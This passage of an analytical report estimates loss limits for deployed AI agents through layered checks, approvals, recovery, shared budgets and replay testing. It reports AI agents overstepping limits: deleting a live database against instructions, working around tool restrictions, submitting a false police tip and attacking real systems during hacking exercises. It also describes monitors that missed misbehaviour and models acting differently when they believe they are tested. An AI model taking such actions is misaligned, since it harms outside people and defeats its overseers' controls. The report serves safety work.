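Even when an action can't be reversed, recovery can sometimes prevent the loss. For example, staff can change a leaked password before anyone uses it.

The fourth column shows the effect of a common-cause failure. A forged invoice that gets past the automatic check may well look genuine to a person too. If the approver misses half of what the check missed, 3.65 losses a year remain and the organisation exceeds its limit. It could get back within the limit by improving any one of the other figures:

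- the model's error rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,650
- the check's miss rate, from 10% to 2.7%
- the failure rate of recovery, from 5% to 1.4%

The first result, an average of 0.73 losses a year, still means a 52% chance of at least one loss in any given year. Limiting losses to no more than one year in ten would require an average of about 0.1, a seventh of that figure.

The 0.8% share of irreversible actions is only a rough guide for other organisations. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it couldn't distinguish real ones from tests. Nearly half came from software engineering, where people can often reverse a change. If 5% of the organisation's actions were irreversible, the same four layers would leave 4.6 losses a year instead of 0.73. An organisation should therefore count the irreversible actions in its own logs.

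The same model may already be accurate enough for other actions. Suppose the agents also make 96,000 changes a day that staff can each reverse in ten minutes. At one error in 1,000 changes, staff would make about 35,000 repairs a year, which is work for about three people. If the organisation accepts that workload, these changes need no check, even though the model's error rate is 1,460 times too high for the irreversible ones.

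No practical test could confirm the overall rate, because the rule of three would require 4.4 million irreversible actions, or three years of operation, without a loss. Testing each layer separately is much easier. For instance, the organisation can let staged harmful actions through the automatic check and count how many the approvers stop.

### What the layers cost, and where they fail

If the automatic check screens all 500,000 actions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones, it causes about 5,000 interruptions a day. If each takes a minute to handle, they take 83 hours in total, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. If the check screens only the 4,000 irreversible actions, it causes about 40 interruptions a day.

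The 10% in the table for human approval applies only if a person examines every irreversible action the check lets through, which would take about 67 hours a day at one minute per action. The organisation could save most of this time by showing people only the actions that the check flags. But then nobody would see the 146 errors a year that the check misses, and people would wrongly approve 10% of the 1,314 errors it catches. After recovery, 13.9 losses a year would remain, 19 times as many as if people examined every action the check lets through.

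With full review, only about one in 10,000 actions that reach the approvers is harmful. People who approve thousands of harmless actions in a row tend to stop looking closely, so a 10% miss rate is probably optimistic. They may also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. If 40% of the irreversible actions in the example ran without approval, 3.4 losses a year would remain.

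Recovery is just as easy to overestimate, especially if it depends on the agent. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two leading models recovered from only 22% to 24% of their own failures on long computer tasks without a hint. At that rate, the example would have about 11 losses a year. A clumsy recovery attempt can also do new harm. *UndoBench* (Wang et al., 2026) tests what agents do when the confirmation of a completed action gets lost. Simply retrying repeated the action's outside effects in 53% of trials, which for a payment would mean paying twice.

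*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends planning before deployment how to recover from the damage each kind of action could cause, and requiring more evidence and independent review where that damage is harder to repair.

### Which actions always need a person

An action needs a person's approval if the other layers can't meet the limit without it. In the example, the check and recovery alone would still allow 7.3 losses a year, so the organisation needs people to approve the irreversible actions.

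It may not need approvals for all 4,000 actions, though. Suppose only 100 of them a day could cause a serious loss, such as large payments and deletions of customers' data. The model then makes 36.5 dangerous errors a year, and the check and recovery reduce these to 0.18 losses. That is within the limit without any approvals, but if the true rate of loss were ten times the estimate, there would be 1.8 losses a year. An approver who stopped only half of the errors would reduce that to 0.9, just within the limit. Approving 100 actions a day is manageable, and the extra margin seems worth the effort.

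Sorting actions into classes doesn't automatically reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule, which requires a person's approval for every action in R2 to R4, to records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks. It would have required 1,904 approvals, covering 22% of all actions. A simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have required 1,895. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, however, their rule would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It would have covered the other 11 only because it treats web browsing as a way for data to leak.

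The organisation can also bar its agents from an action altogether, which cuts the exposure to zero. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes letting agents that manage computer systems delete things in a development environment with approval, but never in the live system. Each approval would cover one exact command and expire, so an agent couldn't reuse it for something else.

Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action, because they "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is a good argument for letting agents make reversible changes without advance approval, but a much weaker one for irreversible changes, since interrupting an agent after it has sent an email is too late. The evidence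 also comes mostly from programming, where people can test the results before releasing them.

### Budgets for many agents

Even when every check on a single action works correctly, agents can together do far more harm than an organisation accepts. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the organisation accepts $250,000 of potential losses a day. When an alert about rising prices prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order passes its own check, but the total averages 2.4 times the accepted amount. With 1,000 agents, it reaches 48 times that amount.

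Mohammadi's solution is a shared budget enforced by software outside the agents' control. Before each order, the software estimates how much money the organisation would lose even after cancelling and claiming refunds. It uses a cautious figure of 52% of the order's value, although the average loss is 25%, so a $20,000 order takes $10,400 from the budget. The software blocks any order that would push the total above $250,000. This kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit and let through all routine orders made before the rush, but only 14% of the orders during the rush.

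The budget depends on accurate estimates. When agents misrepresented non-refundable payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. When the event that set off the rush also cut the average refund from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. The second failure seems realistic, since a supplier in a crisis may well stop giving refunds just when many customers want them.

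The worked example has the same weakness, because its 1,460 errors a year are an average and one planted instruction could cause hundreds of errors in an afternoon. In recorded tests that Mohammadi analysed, a single such instruction led to the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it. An organisation whose agents normally take about 170 irreversible actions an hour could pause them automatically when the rate rises well above that.

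An earlier paper on military agents, *The Controllability Trap* (2026), proposes scoring each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). When an agent's total reaches its budget, a person has to authorise the agent again. This is easy to run, but the score measures only how hard an action is to undo, not how much harm it does, so an email that nobody can recall could count as much as the release of a weapon.

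*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes an "autonomy budget" for programming agents that covers money, risk and human attention. Among the plans that meet its mandatory safety rules, the organisation picks the one with the highest expected value after subtracting a weighted amount for each of the three. Bhati leaves the weights to the organisation and presents the idea as something for researchers to test. The attention budget is the most immediately useful part. If staff can together spend 20 hours a day on approvals, and each approval takes a minute, they can approve 1,200 actions a day. An organisation that requires approval for every irreversible action must then limit its agents to 1,200 such actions a day.

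### Evidence for changing a running agent

A new model or a different check can change every figure in the calculation. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an organisation can learn from existing records about such a change before making it.

Suppose a monitor scores each action for risk, and an organisation wants to stop any run as soon as a score exceeds 0.94. The organisation can test this rule on records of past runs. The rule wouldn't change runs whose scores never exceed 0.94, and in the others it would prevent only the harm that came after the stop. The records therefore need to include when harm occurred. In one test, leaving out the timing raised the lowest harm rate that the researchers could guarantee from 6.4% to 15.9%.

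A rule that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else is harder to assess, because the old records don't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues saved copies of the agent's working environment at points where a refusal might occur, then restarted the agent from those copies. They compared two such rules with a harm ceiling of 25%.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
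| Harm rate according to old records alone | 24% to 35% | 10% to 45% |
| Estimate after restarting from saved copies | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live use | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The old records weren't enough to settle either decision, but the restarts settled both with about half the agent activity of a live test. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers told the agent about a rule in advance, it gave up more often than predicted from the records. Replay also didn't help with a new model, which reproduced none of 99 recorded runs.

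The estimates were within one percentage point of the live results. That is accurate enough to test a layer that may miss 10% of errors, but not nearly accurate enough to check an overall limit of seven in ten million. A new model needs its own tests, followed by a staged release.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes making retesting a formal duty. Each agent has a profile that states what it may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls, along with the supporting evidence. A major change to the model, tools or permissions can cancel the profile. Failing a safety minimum also blocks the profile, so the minimum limits harm in a way that high average performance cannot offset.

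### Published figures and current practice

Hsu and colleagues say that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permissions, autonomy and safeguards in a form that others can test. American banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk management excludes agents. For now, an organisation therefore has to derive its own numbers.

Most of the numbers researchers publish are illustrative. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four risk tiers, with irreversible harm in the highest, but gives no error rates for them. It also assigns tiers by field, so all of healthcare counts as critical, even though an agent that only looks up a clinic's opening hours hardly needs the same safeguards as one that changes prescriptions.

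For a care robot, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assumes that three safety layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the layers failed independently, all three would fail together 0.04% of the time, and at least one would fail 21% of the time. The lower rate applies if each layer can catch any error, and the higher rate applies if each guards against a different danger.

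Insurers need similar figures because they must estimate losses before setting a premium. Zhao and colleagues cite ElevenLabs, which announced insurance for its AI agents in February 2026. Such policies could provide useful data on loss rates if insurers publish their claims data.

Developers seem to rely mainly on judgement. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. The developers generally dealt with risks to the product and the business before wider harms such as loss of privacy. They limited what their agents could do and added human oversight, but had no reliable way to assess whether these measures worked. The interviews cover only one company, though it has an ethics board and its own AI governance software.

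One of the developers had set a minimum performance of 80% for an agent that works on computer systems, reasoning that below this level it would be "actively harming your system". That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 20% of results do harm. If 1 in 200 of them did, the agent would match the worked example's error rate of 1 in 1,000. If all of them did, the same three layers of protection would leave 146 serious losses a year.

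## How current AI agents measure against such limits

The limit in the worked example was about seven losses per ten million irreversible actions. Tests of current models usually find error rates of several per cent, but few measure the kinds of errors that a harm limit covers.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people can solve, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each containing four variations of one problem. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but passed only 86% of families on average.

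| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Families passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would pass only about 70% of families. It does better because it tends to get the same few questions wrong every time, which also makes repetition a poor safeguard. Three extra tries raised its chance of getting at least one right answer by only 0.1 percentage points, so a majority vote among its own answers would remove almost none of its errors.

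A second model may not catch these errors either, because different models often fail on the same question. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, in 78 of 108 tries. The other three questions together had only 11 failures.

People may be better checkers, at least for errors of this kind. Across 19 types of task, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models. Models did worst on images, and people did worst on logical deduction. But the people in the study solved the questions without seeing a model's answer. They also got only 90.8% of the families' original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three in four people solved.

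The error rates also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families when it reasoned at length and 63.1% when it reasoned briefly, so a deployer who switches to a cheaper setting after testing needs to test again.

GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is about 30,000 times the limit in the worked example, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes errors more common than in ordinary work. The models also had no tools and took no actions, so their wrong answers did no harm.

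### Tests of agents with tools

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents that take actions. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their twelve measures cover four aspects of reliability.

| Aspect | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task under the same conditions | Low for all models, and often no better for larger ones |
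| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes many to fail |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Calibration has improved, but on GAIA the agents are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Severity of errors | Have a language model look for broken rules and grade them | The newest models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

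The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is a task's success rate over the five runs. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores close to zero. Both have the same accuracy, but a deployer can avoid giving the consistent one the tasks it fails.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. But the newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from mid-2026, and none of the current leaders were tested. In Kelly and colleagues' newer results, the more accurate models are nearly always also more consistent, so the gap between accuracy and consistency may be narrowing among the best models.

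The severity score is the measure closest to a harm limit. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Aviation's scale, by contrast, makes the allowed probability a hundred times smaller with each step up in severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters.

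The test is also far too small to check a strict limit. Even if a model committed no serious violations in the 130 customer-service runs, the upper confidence bound on its rate of serious violations would be about 2.3%.

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for agents that configure computer networks. An agent should complete its task without damaging other customers' services in more than about one run in 100,000, in line with the "five nines" (99.999%) reliability that telecoms companies aim for. According to the paper, no current system is near this standard.

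Its experiments can't show that, because none of the 88 runs damaged another service. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a damage rate of up to 3.4%, which is 3,400 times the target. Showing that an agent meets the target would take about 300,000 runs without damage. But the agents often failed to finish their tasks, so the claim is better supported for task completion than for damage.

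### Whether agents stop when they should

An agent that stopped or asked for help whenever it couldn't do a task properly would avoid many harmful errors, but agents often continue anyway. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

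Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also used link shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

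The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of prohibited ones, because it would have blocked actions nobody had thought of.

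More serious cases came from hacking exercises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise with live internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs across Anthropic and OpenAI models, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project.

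In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. When researchers recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30%. If a model's restraint were treated as a protection layer, it would fail on about 30% to 80% of demands in this situation. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows failure on at most 10%.

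One model in the original incidents stopped on its own after realising that its target was real. But when the researchers reran it from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so a single case of restraint is weak evidence of what the agent will do next time.

Restraint can also fail for the same reason as other layers, which is another example of common-cause failure. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it accepted that reasoning too.

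Counting an agent's restraint as a separate layer can also credit it twice. If a test counts only the harmful actions the agent takes, the error rate already reflects every time it stopped itself. An organisation should add a layer for restraint only if the error rate also includes harmful actions the agent considered and then abandoned.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Clear instructions also seem to help. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in an exercise, but it did so much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Deployers should give every agent a working way to stop, which takes little effort to test.

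### How quickly anyone notices

Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. That safeguard belonged to the police, so Anthropic couldn't have counted on it when deciding what the agent was allowed to do.

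Anthropic took even longer to find one of the hacking incidents, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed it by leaving out a set of runs that also had internet access.

In the worked example, recovery prevents 95% of the losses that would otherwise follow an error, but slow detection weakens it. If staff learn of half the errors too late to act, recovery fails 52.5% of the time instead of 5%. Expected losses then rise from 0.73 to 7.7 a year, even though the agent makes no more mistakes. A deployer should therefore work out how long each kind of error remains repairable, which may be minutes for a leaked password, and set a detection deadline within that time.

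Some errors need to be caught before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

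### Gaps in the evidence

Benchmarks don't have the same mix of tasks as real use, and the mix can greatly change the result. The four hacking incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe, which works out to roughly one harmful run per 69 million records. That rate is far below the limit of seven in ten million, but very few of the records involved a hacking exercise with an accidental internet connection. In a recreation of that situation, one model acted harmfully 80% of the time.

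Figures from routine monitoring reflect ordinary use more closely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and transferring data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. At these upper bounds, 500,000 outputs a day would include 50 circumventions and one unauthorised transfer. The true numbers could be much lower, or higher if the monitors miss cases.

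Automated judges also make errors. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong in *Humanity's First Exam* and flagged 3% of them as possibly right, which is about 0.3% of all answers. That hardly affects a comparison between models that score 92% and 86%, but it is 300 times ANI-Gamut's target for damage. The second model also wasn't used to check for wrong answers that the judge had accepted. Benchmarks can contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

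Agents may also behave differently when they think they are in a test. In Anthropic's recreations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% rate could therefore overstate how often they would take such actions in a real system. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave in actual use.

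Records of near misses would help fill these gaps, but companies rarely publish them. If one uncaught error in 20 leads to a loss, an organisation that records every uncaught error has 20 times as many events to learn from as one that records only losses. To calculate an error rate, the organisation also needs to record how many actions its agents took.

### Making do with less accuracy

Even an agent that makes many errors can be safe enough if it can do little damage and people can repair that damage. Suppose an agent gets 2.2% of its actions wrong, the best error rate in *Humanity's First Exam*. If every wrong irreversible action caused a serious loss, the agent could take only about 45 irreversible actions a year without exceeding a limit of one serious loss a year. With the automatic check, human approval and recovery from the worked example, it could take about 250 a day. If the approvers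 missed half the errors that reached them, it could still take about 50 a day.

Reversible work allows far more errors, as long as staff have time to fix them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions. They say an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

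Narrow permissions can also make an agent more successful. Bracciale and colleagues compared agents that could type any command into a network's devices with agents that could only submit structured requests, which separate software checked, carried out and reversed if necessary. On a task that changed a live customer's network, the unrestricted agents failed all six times, while the restricted ones succeeded all six times with about a ninth of the computing work. Neither kind of agent harmed other customers' services. The researchers attribute this partly to agents giving up when stuck, and partly to the network keeping each customer's traffic separate. Adding a list of forbidden commands made no difference to the damage.

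Each was run only six times, and engineers had already done much of the difficult work when they built the software that handled the requests. A fault in that software could affect every agent that uses it. Agents also can't use structured requests to make changes that the designers didn't foresee, so some tasks will still need broader access or a person.

Restrictions can also fail. Anthropic believes its four hacking incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The same outside partner built all the exercises, and each had a misconfiguration that left the connection open. Anthropic concludes that Claude should behave well even when other layers fail, which is a sensible aim for a developer. But restrictions are a better place for a deployer to start because they are much easier to test. An engineer can find an open internet connection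 in minutes, while showing that an agent would misuse one less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.
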